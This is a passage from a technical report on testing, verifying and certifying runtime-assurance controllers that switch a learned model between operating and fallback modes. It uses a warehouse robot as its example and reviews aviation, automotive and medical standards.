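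### Transitions and combinations

*Transition coverage* requires at least one test of every transition in the table. The robot's table has five of the six possible transitions, because the robot never goes directly from Stopped to model mode. Five tests would show whether each works under ordinary conditions, but they would not have found either mistake in the draft table. The draft had no transition to test for a stale bound in model mode, and the reset button works correctly as long as the sensor does.

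*Covering arrays* reduce the number of input combinations to test. In a pairwise array, every pair of values from two different inputs occurs together in at least one test. The robot needs ten such tests per mode, or 30 in all. The reduction is much larger for a controller with 20 yes-or-no inputs, which has more than a million input combinations per mode but needs only eight tests per mode to cover every pair.

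The draft's conflict involved only two input values (a broken sensor and a pressed reset button), so a pairwise array always includes it. The gap involved three (a working sensor, a working monitor and a stale bound), so a pairwise array might miss it. An array that covers every group of three values would include it, and takes 20 tests per mode, or 60 in all. For a controller this small, running all 120 tests is simpler.

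### Complete tests of a state machine

Even those 120 tests can pass if the code carries out the right action but ends up in the wrong mode. The *W-method*, a classic technique for testing state machines, also checks the mode that follows:

1. Bring the controller into each mode by the shortest route.
2. Apply each possible input and check the action.
3. Apply further inputs that reveal which mode the controller is now in.

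For the robot, step 3 needs only one input, in which the monitor goes silent, the sensor works and nobody presses reset. The controller responds differently in each mode. In model mode it ignores the network and calls the operator, in clear-only mode it only calls the operator, and in Stopped it does nothing. The full set therefore still has 120 tests. Each test has at most four steps, because reaching a mode takes at most two, applying the input takes one and identifying the result takes one. The suite in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (2021) has the same maximum length, for the same reason.

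If the code has only three internal states and checks the right guards, passing all 120 tests proves that it follows the table for input sequences of any length. But no four-step test would reveal an added counter that made the code stop checking the sensor after the third reset. Engineers can allow for hidden states by inserting every possible input before the final step, but one extra state raises the number of tests to 4,800 and two raise it to 192,000. A minimum time in a mode also increases the number of tests, because a 30-second timer that counts ten steps per second has 300 states.

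Examining the source code is therefore a better way to rule out hidden states. Gleirscher and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, do this for a controller that protects a person working beside a welding robot. The controller reacts to three hazards, such as the person approaching the active welder, and resumes normal work once the danger is over. Each hazard can be inactive, active or mitigated, so the controller has at most 27 states. Verifying the program that generates the controller's code would be very hard, so the researchers test the generated code against a simpler state machine. They use static analysis to confirm that both have the same number of states and the same guards. They derive their tests with the H-method, which needs far fewer cases than the W-method.

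The test equipment could also hide a fault. To check for this, Gleirscher and Peleska propose *mutation testing*, in which a program makes small changes to the controller's code and the tests must detect every change that affects its behaviour. The paper describes work in progress and does not report how many faults the method found. Complete tests cover only the logic of the source code. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* advises against using them as evidence that the finished combination of hardware and software is correct.

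### Thresholds and timers

A complete suite can use one value to represent a whole range, for instance 12% for every bound between 10% and 19%. If someone typed 18% instead of 19% in the code, that test would still pass. *Boundary tests* catch this mistake because they use values exactly at each limit and just beyond it. They also catch rounding errors. In many programming languages, 0.1 in single precision is slightly larger than 0.1 in double precision, so code that mixes the two could treat a bound of exactly 10% as too high.

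Timers need the same kind of test. If the designers added a minimum of 60 seconds before a promotion, the controller should refuse a promotion after 59 seconds and allow it after 61. It should still allow a demotion after one second.

### Breaking the monitor on purpose

All these tests send chosen inputs to the controller. *Fault injection* instead disrupts the monitor that produces those inputs, to test whether the controller detects the fault. Engineers can stop the monitor, delay its messages, or make it send an impossible value, such as a miss rate of 190%.

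The more dangerous faults produce plausible values. Suppose the monitor keeps sending its last good bound with a new time stamp. The controller regularly receives a bound below 19% that appears current, so every guard works as intended and the network stays in control, however bad it has become. The same happens if the monitor records misses as catches. The robot's table cannot detect either fault. The designers could add a self-test that regularly gives the monitor a recorded set of cases in which the network missed half the collisions. If the resulting bound is not above 19%, the controller should treat the monitor as silent.

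Fault injection covers only the faults that engineers think of. It also doesn't show how often the monitor would catch the network's real mistakes.

### Searching for failures in simulation

The tests so far leave out the machine's movement. A controller might choose the right mode while the robot is turning too fast to brake safely. There are too many combinations of position and speed to test them all, but engineers can have a program search for dangerous ones.

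*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) applies such a search to an aircraft that taxis by camera. Each simulated run down the runway takes about three minutes, so one simulator can complete at most 480 runs a day. After each run, the search updates a statistical model of the conditions in which the system is safe, then chooses the next run where the result would be most informative, mainly near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions.

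The system had two neural networks that did the same job. One had a small bias on one side of the centre line, and the other made large errors far from the line on the opposite side. Both worked satisfactorily in the complete system because the steering program tolerated their errors. The controller can also use these results to choose which network to use in which conditions. This adds another kind of switch to test, and the researchers require that it not cause harsh changes in the control signal or repeated switching. Their design can make the change gradually instead of all at once.

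A search like this can find failures with relatively few runs, but it does not measure how common they are. If a fifth of the runs fail, that may be because the program chose difficult conditions.

### A test list for the robot

These methods give the warehouse robot a fairly short list:

| Test | Number |
|---|---|
| Every input in every mode, followed by a silent monitor to identify the new mode | 120 |
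| Bound exactly at and just above 19% in model mode, and 10% in clear-only mode | 4 |
| Bound exactly one hour old and slightly older, and monitor silent for exactly one second and slightly longer, in both moving modes | 8 |
| Bound that is not a number, negative or above 100%, in both moving modes | 6 |
| Monitor stopped, delayed, frozen with new time stamps, or recording misses as catches, in both moving modes | 8 |
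| Sensor failure, silent monitor or high bound at the start, middle and end of a simulated move | 9 |
| New network installed while the old network's bound is still fresh | 1 |

That makes 156 short tests, which a computer could run after every change to the software. The last test checks that the controller discards the old bound. Under the corrected table, the bound then counts as missing, and the robot goes into clear-only mode until the new network qualifies for its own permission. A useful additional test would feed the controller a long run of random inputs and compare its behavior with that of a second program that follows the table, which might reveal hidden counters.

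### Proving that the monitor matches its specification

Tests of the controller are worth little if the monitor calculates the wrong bound. Engineers often write a monitor in a specialised language and compile it into code that runs on the machine. The compiler may introduce faults that nobody can find by reading the specification.

Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, built a tool that looks for such faults in monitors written in Copilot, a language that NASA uses for experimental drones and rovers. Each time Copilot generates a monitor in the C programming language, the tool tries to prove two things:

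- The specification and the C code start in matching states.
- If their states match and both receive the same input, they raise the same alarms and their next states match too.

By induction, they then behave identically for as long as the monitor runs, which no finite number of ordinary tests could show by itself.

While the researchers were developing the tool, it found several faults in Copilot's compiler. Some caused unsafe use of memory, and others produced C code that did not match the specification. For instance, the function that gives the sign of a number should return 0 for the input 0, but the C version returned 1. The Copilot developers have fixed all the reported faults. Building the tool took just under a year, much less time than projects that verify an entire compiler take.

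NASA's Langley Research Center used it for monitors that flew on drones and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before they happened. For another monitor, which checks whether a drone is too close to other aircraft, the main proof took less than a second.

The proof still relies on the compiler to translate the C code correctly. It also shows only that both versions perform the same decimal arithmetic in the same order, not that rounding errors are harmless. More importantly, the specification may be wrong.

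Scott and colleagues use the example of a thermostat that turns the heating on when the average of its last five readings is below 18°C. Its memory starts with five invented readings of 19.5°C, so in a room at 15°C the average falls below 18°C only after two real readings. The proof would show that the C code has the same delay. Similarly, a miss-rate monitor whose memory started full of invented catches could pass the proof and still show a low miss rate for a new network that had not yet caught anything.

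### False alarms can cost as much as misses

Correct code still leaves the question of how often the whole system will fail. A rough estimate is

total failure rate = model failure rate × share the monitor misses + switching rate × failure probability per handover

Suppose the model fails dangerously 10⁻³ times per hour, or once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses 1% of these failures. That contributes 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. If the controller also switches 0.1 times per hour and one handover in 10,000 goes wrong, handovers contribute another 10⁻⁵. The total is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 50 times lower than for the model alone, but half of the remaining risk comes from the switching. (If the fallback can cause accidents while it is in control, engineers have to add those separately.)

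In 1,000 hours, this model fails about once and the controller switches 100 times. Nearly all the switches are therefore demotions caused by false alarms, or the promotions that follow them. A more sensitive monitor may make the system less safe, as in the following figures, which assume that halving the share of failures the monitor misses doubles the number of switches.

| Share missed | Switches per hour | Failures per hour from misses | Failures per hour from handovers | Total per hour |
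|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

*Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) likewise combines failures to act with unnecessary actions in its analysis of monitored systems proposed for aircraft. Handovers should contribute very little for the warehouse robot, because it can wait. Handovers matter much more for an aircraft or a car, where the fallback has to take over while the vehicle is moving.

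### Why the missed share needs real failures

The 1% in this example has to be the share of *the model's own failures* that the monitor misses. Engineers can produce artificial faults by the thousand, but measuring the share with them can give too low a figure, because the monitor and the model can fail for the same reason. Suppose fog causes a tenth of the model's failures, and the monitor misses all of those and 1% of the rest. It then misses 10.9% of all failures, which makes the first term of the formula almost 11 times as large. Artificial faults injected in clear weather would still give 1%.

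Software engineers found the same problem when they tried to make programs safer by having separate teams write several versions. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably a difficult one, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. This can happen even if the teams worked independently.

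Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, show how easily testing can miss dependence between failures. Suppose each of three software versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, over 300 times higher, a 100-year test would still probably find no joint failures.

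To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 1% of failures, engineers need to observe 299 real failures and the monitor must catch them all. At one failure per 1,000 hours, this takes about 299,000 hours, or 34 years on one machine. Showing directly that undetected failures occur at most 10⁻⁵ times per hour, which is the same overall rate, takes about 300,000 hours by the rule of three. Assessing the model and the monitor separately therefore saves no testing time if engineers measure both in ordinary operation. Testing takes even longer if the monitor must miss a smaller share of failures or if the model fails less often.

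Handovers are different because engineers can trigger them on purpose. They need about 30,000 successful handovers to show that at most one in 10,000 goes wrong. Normal operation at 0.1 switches per hour would again take 300,000 hours to produce that many. If each handover took three minutes in a simulator, one simulator would need 1,500 hours, and ten could finish in about a week. But the handovers must start in realistic situations, including those that follow a real failure of the model.

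The other way to reduce testing is to make the monitor so simple that it may have no faults. Littlewood and Rushby analyse systems with one such "possibly perfect" part. A simple version of the reasoning avoids having to measure how often the model and monitor fail together by assuming the worst, that an imperfect monitor misses every failure of the model. If the model's expected failure rate is 10⁻³ per hour, and there is a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect, regardless of how often the model fails, the expected rate of undetected failures is at most 10⁻³ × 1% = 10⁻⁵ per hour.

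This argument works for a monitor that compares an accurately measured distance with a limit, but not for a detector of unfamiliar images. Such a detector can miss many failures even if its code is flawless, as the monitors for runway images did.

### One failure in a billion hours

A traditional requirement for the most critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement could still have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

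Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour requires about 3 × 10⁹ hours of testing without a failure. One machine running continuously would need about 340,000 years, and 10,000 machines would need about 34. Butler and Finelli consider a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before its first failure, and 10,000 copies would take about 114 years to accumulate that many hours.

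Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by another route. Suppose an observer has no prior opinion about a system and then sees it work for *t*₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will work for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours, but only a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. An observer would need to have seen a billion hours without a failure to give it a 50% chance of surviving a billion more. Other evidence, such as a simple design, can justify a more favorable starting opinion, but if the test is short, almost all the final confidence comes from that opinion.

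Finding and fixing faults helps less as the system improves, because the common faults appear first. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the time spent on testing was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure; after 130 failures, it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of use.

These results do not set the same limit for every system. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini deny that they had proposed a fixed numerical ceiling. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible, but other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment works and correctly recognises failures. If there is a 1% chance that the equipment overlooks a serious fault, running the test for ten times as long does not remove that 1%.

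An adaptation rule also divides the available evidence between its modes. If the fallback is in control 1% of the time, the system must run 100 times as long to produce as much evidence about the fallback as it would if the fallback were always in control. To show that the fallback fails at most once in 10,000 hours, engineers need about 30,000 hours in that mode, which takes three million hours of ordinary operation. They can run the fallback more often on purpose, but success on a quiet afternoon doesn't show that it can take over in fog just after the model has made a mistake.

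### What to repeat after retraining

Retraining changes the whole model, so its earlier record is weak evidence about the new version. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about ordinary software repairs. A repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and running the repaired program for a long time seems to be the only way to become confident that it hasn't. The argument is at least as strong for a neural network, because the changes can't be traced to a few lines.

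A fixed rule, monitor and fallback limit how much work engineers have to repeat:

| Evidence | After retraining the model |
|---|---|
| Completeness check, tests of the controller's logic, proof of the monitor's code | Still valid if the rule and code are unchanged |
| Verification of the fallback | Still valid |
| Model's error rates and starting bound | Measure again |
| Share of failures the monitor misses, and its false alarms | Measure again |
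| A monitor that reads values inside the model | Rebuild and test again |
| Handover tests | Repeat, since the new model may hand over in different situations |

For the robot, 146 of the 156 tests cover only the controller and monitor, so their results remain valid after retraining. Rerunning these tests takes little effort anyway. Reusing the proofs and reviews saves more work, as does reusing any evidence about the fallback that took years to collect. A guarantee that holds for any model, such as the one for the drone's distance guard, also remains valid after retraining. To keep track of which evidence still applies, Zheng and colleagues recommend documenting the assumptions and guarantees of each learned component, and updating this record together with the model and its training data.

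Vin and colleagues measured how much testing such a division can save. In their emergency-braking system, a proof based on the manufacturers' guarantees for the radar and laser covered 35% of conditions, so they only had to test the other 65%. After eight hours of simulation, they showed that the car kept a safe distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with at least 91.55% when they tested the whole system. The divided approach gave a stronger result after 15 minutes than whole-system testing did after eight hours.

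In a second case, a drone flying along a wall, the proof covered 53% of conditions and reduced the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.39% to 0.19%, again after eight hours. Both systems were simplified, and the proofs depend on sensor guarantees that the researchers assumed rather than tested.

Retraining the camera's model would not affect the proof for the car, but the engineers would have to retest the other 65% of conditions. If a model changes often, even a large fleet may not finish such tests in time. A company that retrained its warehouse robots every month would need more than 400 of them working around the clock to collect 300,000 hours of evidence before the next version.

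## What certifiers accept

A company that retrains its model every month will rarely have time to retest the whole system, so the scope of the authority's approval matters. If the approval covers the model, the authority must review it again after every retraining. If it covers only the adaptation rule, it establishes that the controller switches modes as written, but not that the machine is safe in the new mode. If it covers the whole system, including the monitor and the fallback, the company may be able to replace the model without restarting certification.

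Aviation guidance on runtime assurance mostly aims at approving the whole bounded system. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the main standard in this area, warn that people easily mistake runtime assurance for a way to certify a complex flight controller. Certification applies to the parts that surround the controller and limit its effects. Guidance documents differ on how much evidence about the model is still needed.

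### Why the rule is traceable and the network is not

Developers of airborne software usually follow DO-178C, and aviation authorities accept compliance with this standard as evidence for certification. It requires developers to link each requirement to the code that implements it and the code back to a requirement, and to test against the requirements. For software whose failure could be catastrophic (Level A), the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's result on its own.

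An adaptation rule fits this method well. The corrected row 11 of the warehouse robot's table releases the brake if the operator presses reset and the sensor works. These two conditions need three tests: both true, only the sensor condition true, and only the reset condition true. The draft table had a conflict in the last case. A reviewer can find the few lines of code for row 11, and any line that belongs to no row is suspect. The fallback, which moves the robot only when nothing is near, is just as easy to trace.

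Reviewers learn very little about a neural network from this method. The code that runs a network consists mostly of multiplication and addition, and processing a single image can run nearly all of it, so complete code coverage is easy to achieve and almost worthless. The network's answers depend on its weights, which are numbers set by training, and nobody can write a meaningful requirement for one weight. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, told a conference of Asia-Pacific authorities that it may be difficult to describe such behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones. It added that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

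Engineers therefore need other evidence for the network. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists what NASA researchers consider necessary. The data have to be representative, relevant, complete and accurate, and the network has to cope with new and disturbed inputs. Engineers also have to measure performance during development, after training, and again after converting the network into the program that will run on the aircraft. The last measurement matters because the conversion may round the weights or change the order of the arithmetic.

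The list covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before installation and then stay fixed. It also doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk requires. A developer can therefore use it to plan the work, but not to predict whether an authority will accept the result.

### The ASTM standard

The standards organisation ASTM takes a different approach in F3269-21, which it wrote mainly for drones. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* applies to any "Complex Function", meaning a component that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance. It may be a neural network, but also a car part with a long service record whose source code is unavailable. Four assured components surround it:

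| Component | Main obligation | Equivalent in the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Input Manager | Check incoming data and pass on only data that the other components can trust | Sensor self-test, age check on the bound |
| Safety Monitor | Detect misbehaviour and select which function controls the output | Miss-rate monitor and transition table |
| RTA Switch | Pass on the output of the selected function, and only that one | Code that uses or ignores the network |
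| Recovery Function | Be ready when selected, and keep the machine safe | Clear-only driving, braking |

ASTM's run-time assurance (RTA) standard puts the decision to switch inside the Safety Monitor, so most of what an autonomy controller does belongs there. The Safety Monitor can also return control to the Complex Function, so the standard covers promotions as well as demotions.

The components that bound the Complex Function have to meet the assurance level set by a safety assessment. Nagarajan's group explain that the applicant first works out the level that the Complex Function's job would normally require. If that is Level A, the components that bound it need Level A too. The architecture keeps the required level of assurance the same but moves the work to simpler components that can meet it.

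*Coverage* limits the model to operating points where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the machine safe. Suppose the warehouse has a ramp too steep for a loaded robot's brakes. The monitor can still count missed collisions there, but stopping would not be safe, so the designers have to fit better brakes or keep the model off the ramp.

The standard also separates the limit that the machine must never break from the threshold at which the monitor acts. For the drone that follows a leader, the limit is the required gap of 20 m and the threshold is the switching gap of 50 m. Breaking the limit counts as a failure of the RTA system, even if the model caused it. Both values may change during operation, so the switching gap could depend on the current speed, but designers have to determine in advance how they are set.

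The rule that assured components must not use unassured data directly particularly affects reliability guards, because everything the network produces is unassured, including its confidence scores. Nagarajan and colleagues report that the working group was still discussing whether the Complex Function's output should pass through the Input Manager before reaching the monitor. For a guard that relies on confidence scores, such a check could reject impossible values but could not verify that a plausible score, such as 0.95, was justified.

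The standard leaves many choices to the applicant. If several monitors recommend different recoveries, the designers must define a clear order of priority, but the standard doesn't prescribe one. The applicant sets the safety margins and has to prevent rapid switching. Combining the hardware with the software is outside the standard's scope. A person may serve as a recovery function. In one of the standard's examples, the second backup for a learning autopilot is the pilot, who can disengage it or take the controls. Relying on the pilot is reasonable only where the pilot has enough time to react.

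ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), in a version that marks the changes since 2017, contains a principle from the first edition that is close to a reliability guard. Under that principle, repeated use of a recovery function during one mission was a possible sign that the Complex Function was not working properly. A controller could apply this by counting demotions and withdrawing the model for the rest of the mission after, say, the third. This method needs no labelled cases, but a faulty monitor would have the same effect as a faulty model.

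The applicant uses the standard to derive requirements, adds them to the specification of the larger system, and verifies them. The authority still has to accept that this is enough for approval. If it does, the applicant can upgrade the Complex Function after the initial certification with few changes to the approval, which is the standard's main attraction for a company that retrains monthly.

### NASA's recommendations

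In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, Brat and Pai (2023) make preliminary recommendations for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They point out that aviation has used similar mechanisms for years. Some military aircraft carry a system that warns the pilot of an imminent collision with the ground and takes control if the pilot doesn't respond. Satellite-navigation receivers compare redundant signals to detect a faulty one.

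Most of Brat and Pai's recommendations agree with ASTM's standard, but they differ on assuring the model. ASTM offers runtime assurance as a possible alternative to assurance during design. Brat and Pai would still hold developers to every obligation to assure the monitored component, as a second line of defence, because connecting a model, a monitor and a fallback can create hazards that none of them has alone. They also quote ASTM's warning against using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed function.

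The proof for the follower drone holds for any model within certain speed limits, but there are still reasons to examine the model. A bad model triggers the fallback more often, and each handover carries some risk. A model may also supply measurements that the guard depends on. NASA's stricter position therefore seems right for a machine that has to hand over control while moving fast, though ASTM's may be enough for a robot that can stop and wait.

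Several recommendations turn problems from the earlier examples into duties:

- *Independence.* Conditions that cause the model to fail must not disable the monitor or the fallback. The taxiing aircraft's camera-based monitor might not meet this in glare.
- *Recovery from any viable state.* Engineers have to verify that the fallback works from every state in which the monitor might call on it, not only from typical ones.
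- *Two kinds of response.* A real violation should trigger the fallback, while a deviation that suggests a false reading should trigger a self-test.
- *Stable switching.* Moving between the model and the fallback must not make the machine unstable.
- *Records.* The system has to store monitoring data for later analysis.

Brat and Pai also accept that a monitor for a more critical function may raise more false alarms. This is sensible only up to a point, because too many handovers can increase the total risk.

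Their list of unfinished work includes "complex mode switching rules that could potentially defeat the monitoring". This could happen in the warehouse robot, whose CUSUM demotes the network when a score reaches 30. Suppose the software resets the score to 0 at every mode change, and a loose cable stops the robot every few minutes. The score might never reach 30, however often the network misses a collision, even though each transition follows the table and the monitor calculates correctly between resets. The existing recommendations require the parts to work together safely but don't yet explain how to check a complicated adaptation rule for such effects.

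### Military airworthiness criteria

US military aircraft have to meet the airworthiness criteria in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023), co-written by a researcher from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, examines how a neural network controller could satisfy them. Its design filters commands rather than switching between controllers. If the follower drone's model outputs a command to accelerate at 2 m/s² when only 0.9 m/s² is safe, the filter reduces the command to 0.9 m/s² instead of making the drone brake.

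The handbook assumes that engineers can verify the controller and the vehicle directly. In simplified notation, the usual reasoning is

*C* ∧ *V*, therefore *P*

where *C* and *V* are the verified properties of the controller and the vehicle, and *P* is the airworthiness of the aircraft. With runtime assurance it becomes

*C*′ ∧ *R* ∧ *V*′, therefore *P*

Here *R* stands for the verified properties of the filter. The advantage is that *C*′ can be much easier to show than *C*. But the handbook doesn't explain why these three together should be enough, so the applicant has to.

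Rowanhill's group went through the relevant criteria in two sections of the handbook and found two criteria that a complex network could not easily meet by the listed methods. One requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazards (14.3.3). The other requires a plan for verifying all the system's functions (15.2.3). For these criteria, the group argued that every command goes through the filter, that the filter outputs only commands that satisfy the safety constraints, and that it does so in time.

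The argument depends on barrier functions, which describe the states from which the aircraft can still stay safe. To support them, the applicant must provide a signed-off specification of each constraint, models of the aircraft and of disturbances such as wind, a reviewed derivation, and simulations that include extreme cases.

The argument only partly satisfies criterion 14.3.3, because it covers only hazards that the filter's constraints prevent. For example, a filter that keeps an aircraft inside its permitted area does not prevent an engine from overheating. The researchers list no such limitation for 15.2.3. They worked with an abstract design, and they do not report that an airworthiness authority accepted the argument.

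### Civil aviation guidance in late 2026

Authorities and industry are also preparing guidance for the learned component, but most of it is unfinished. EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on AI in March 2024 and a proposed third issue on 3 June 2026. On 10 November 2025 it also published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to EASA, the proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and should maintain the current level of safety. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. As of October 2026, these documents are still proposals, but a developer can use them to prepare an application.

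EASA sorts systems by the role they leave to people. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. An adaptation rule can make one system behave like level 3 in good conditions and like level 1 after a demotion. Assessors would presumably have to judge such a system by its most autonomous mode and examine separately whether a person can take over when the mode changes. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It also advises authorities to ask how the operator will detect declining performance and changes in the data, which is the job of a reliability monitor.

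In 2024 the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. The roadmap describes how the agency intends to develop its methods and does not replace certification requirements. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) still cites its first version.

The main industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, set up a joint committee in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what a standard for machine learning would need. The resulting document, called both ARP6983 and ED-324, was still a draft when EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments until mid-September 2025. Committee slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, while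 the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gave 31 December 2026. Grosvenor's group, who develop AI software commercially, describe the standard as still in development.

### Degraded modes in road vehicles

Road vehicle standards deal more directly with worsening perception. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as glare hiding a pedestrian from a working camera. Manufacturers have to look for conditions that trigger such errors and reduce the risk, for instance by restricting the function or returning control to the driver. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI components, including their data, safety argument and monitoring in service.

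UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a documented safety case that also covers faults and degraded operation. It sets no general pass mark for a perception model, so a manufacturer has to justify its own thresholds. A reviewer could accept a 19% limit on missed detections for one vehicle and reject it for another.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, is more specific about handover. The car must detect when the driver needs to take over and issue a request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop itself, normally starting no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. Some drivers in the simulator study described earlier needed more than 25 seconds, so the car cannot rely on the driver to take over in time.

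The system must also keep steering safely during the ten seconds after it requests a takeover, and then until the car stops. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation permits, the car travels about 360 m before it starts to brake. Braking at 4 m/s², normally the maximum for this manoeuvre, takes about another 160 m, bringing the total to over half a kilometre. If the system requests a takeover because its cameras can no longer detect the road, it needs another source of information for that distance, or it has to make the request well before the cameras become unusable.

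### Changes approved in advance

All these rules are easier to apply if the product stays the same. Medical regulators have had to deal with products whose models improve after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. The manufacturer may then make the planned changes without applying again for each one. Under the FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts:

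1. A description of the planned changes, including whether people or software will put them into effect.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their acceptance criteria, and the update procedure.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how several changes might affect one another.

The device has to remain safe and effective and keep its intended use. A manufacturer could plan to retrain a model on images from a new scanner, but not to turn a program that finds fractures into one that finds tumours. In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, an early example of a device with a plan for future modifications. The software helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart.

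A similar plan for the warehouse robot could let the company install a retrained network if it passed the earlier promotion test of 29 catches in a row during silent running. But a network exactly at the 10% limit would pass 4.7% of the time. If the company tested one such network each month, the chance of at least one passing within a year would be about 44%. To keep the yearly chance below 5%, the plan would have to require 52 catches in a row. An authority that approves a change plan should therefore consider the number of updates as well as the test for each one.

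The EU's AI Act contains a comparable rule. A high-risk system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

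A mode switch differs from both kinds of planned change, because it doesn't change the product at all:

| Event | Example | What the authority has to review beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Mode switch | The robot moves from model mode to clear-only mode | Every mode, and the rule for switching |
| Planned change | The company installs a retrained network | The kind of change, the test and its limits |
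| Recomputation | Software creates a new controller while the robot works | The method, and whatever limits its results |

The authority can examine everything the robot might do under a mode switch before the first robot enters service, but for a planned change it has to trust a procedure that has not yet produced results.

A controller recomputed in operation could fall into any of these categories, depending on what the software may change. If the software only selects from controllers that engineers have already verified, it is switching modes, with a longer list to choose from. If it creates new driving decisions inside a fixed guard with a fixed fallback, the new controller can count as ASTM's Complex Function, and the authority does not have to approve each version. If it changes the guard's thresholds, it alters one of the assured components. Under ASTM's definition, designers determine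 these thresholds during design, so the definition would cover thresholds calculated by a fixed formula but probably not those found by an open-ended search.

Fan and Lin's system would need a better acceptance test before an authority approved its procedure in advance. On their first dataset, a network that always answered "safe" would pass the 80% accuracy test, so approving the procedure would mean approving that network too.

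EASA suggests that when an approved organisation uses an AI tool, the tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The same reasoning could apply to a program that recomputes an adaptation rule. A separate checker can quickly test all 120 cases of a table like the robot's and reject any threshold above a fixed limit. But it cannot verify the error rates behind the new thresholds, which are the most doubtful part when the environment changes.

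### An assurance case for the robot

When a standard contains no suitable test, the applicant can present an *assurance case*, which consists of a main claim, an argument that divides it into smaller claims, and evidence for each. Rowanhill and colleagues note that regulators of British nuclear plants and US medical devices, among others, already use assurance cases. Applicants often draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

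For the warehouse robot, the main claim could be that it collides on at most 5% of its moves. The argument is that it never collides in clear-only mode or when stopped, and that it uses model mode only while the network is good enough. This argument requires four smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The robot does not collide in clear-only mode or when stopped | Tests of the proximity sensor and brakes |
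| A miss rate of at most 19% keeps collisions at or below 5% of moves | The collision formula, and an estimate that 25% of encounters are collision courses |
| The monitor detects when the miss rate is no longer acceptable | Ten misses in 210 dangerous cases, later counts from operation, tests of the monitor |
| The controller follows its table | The 120-case check, 156 short tests, a proof of the monitor's code |

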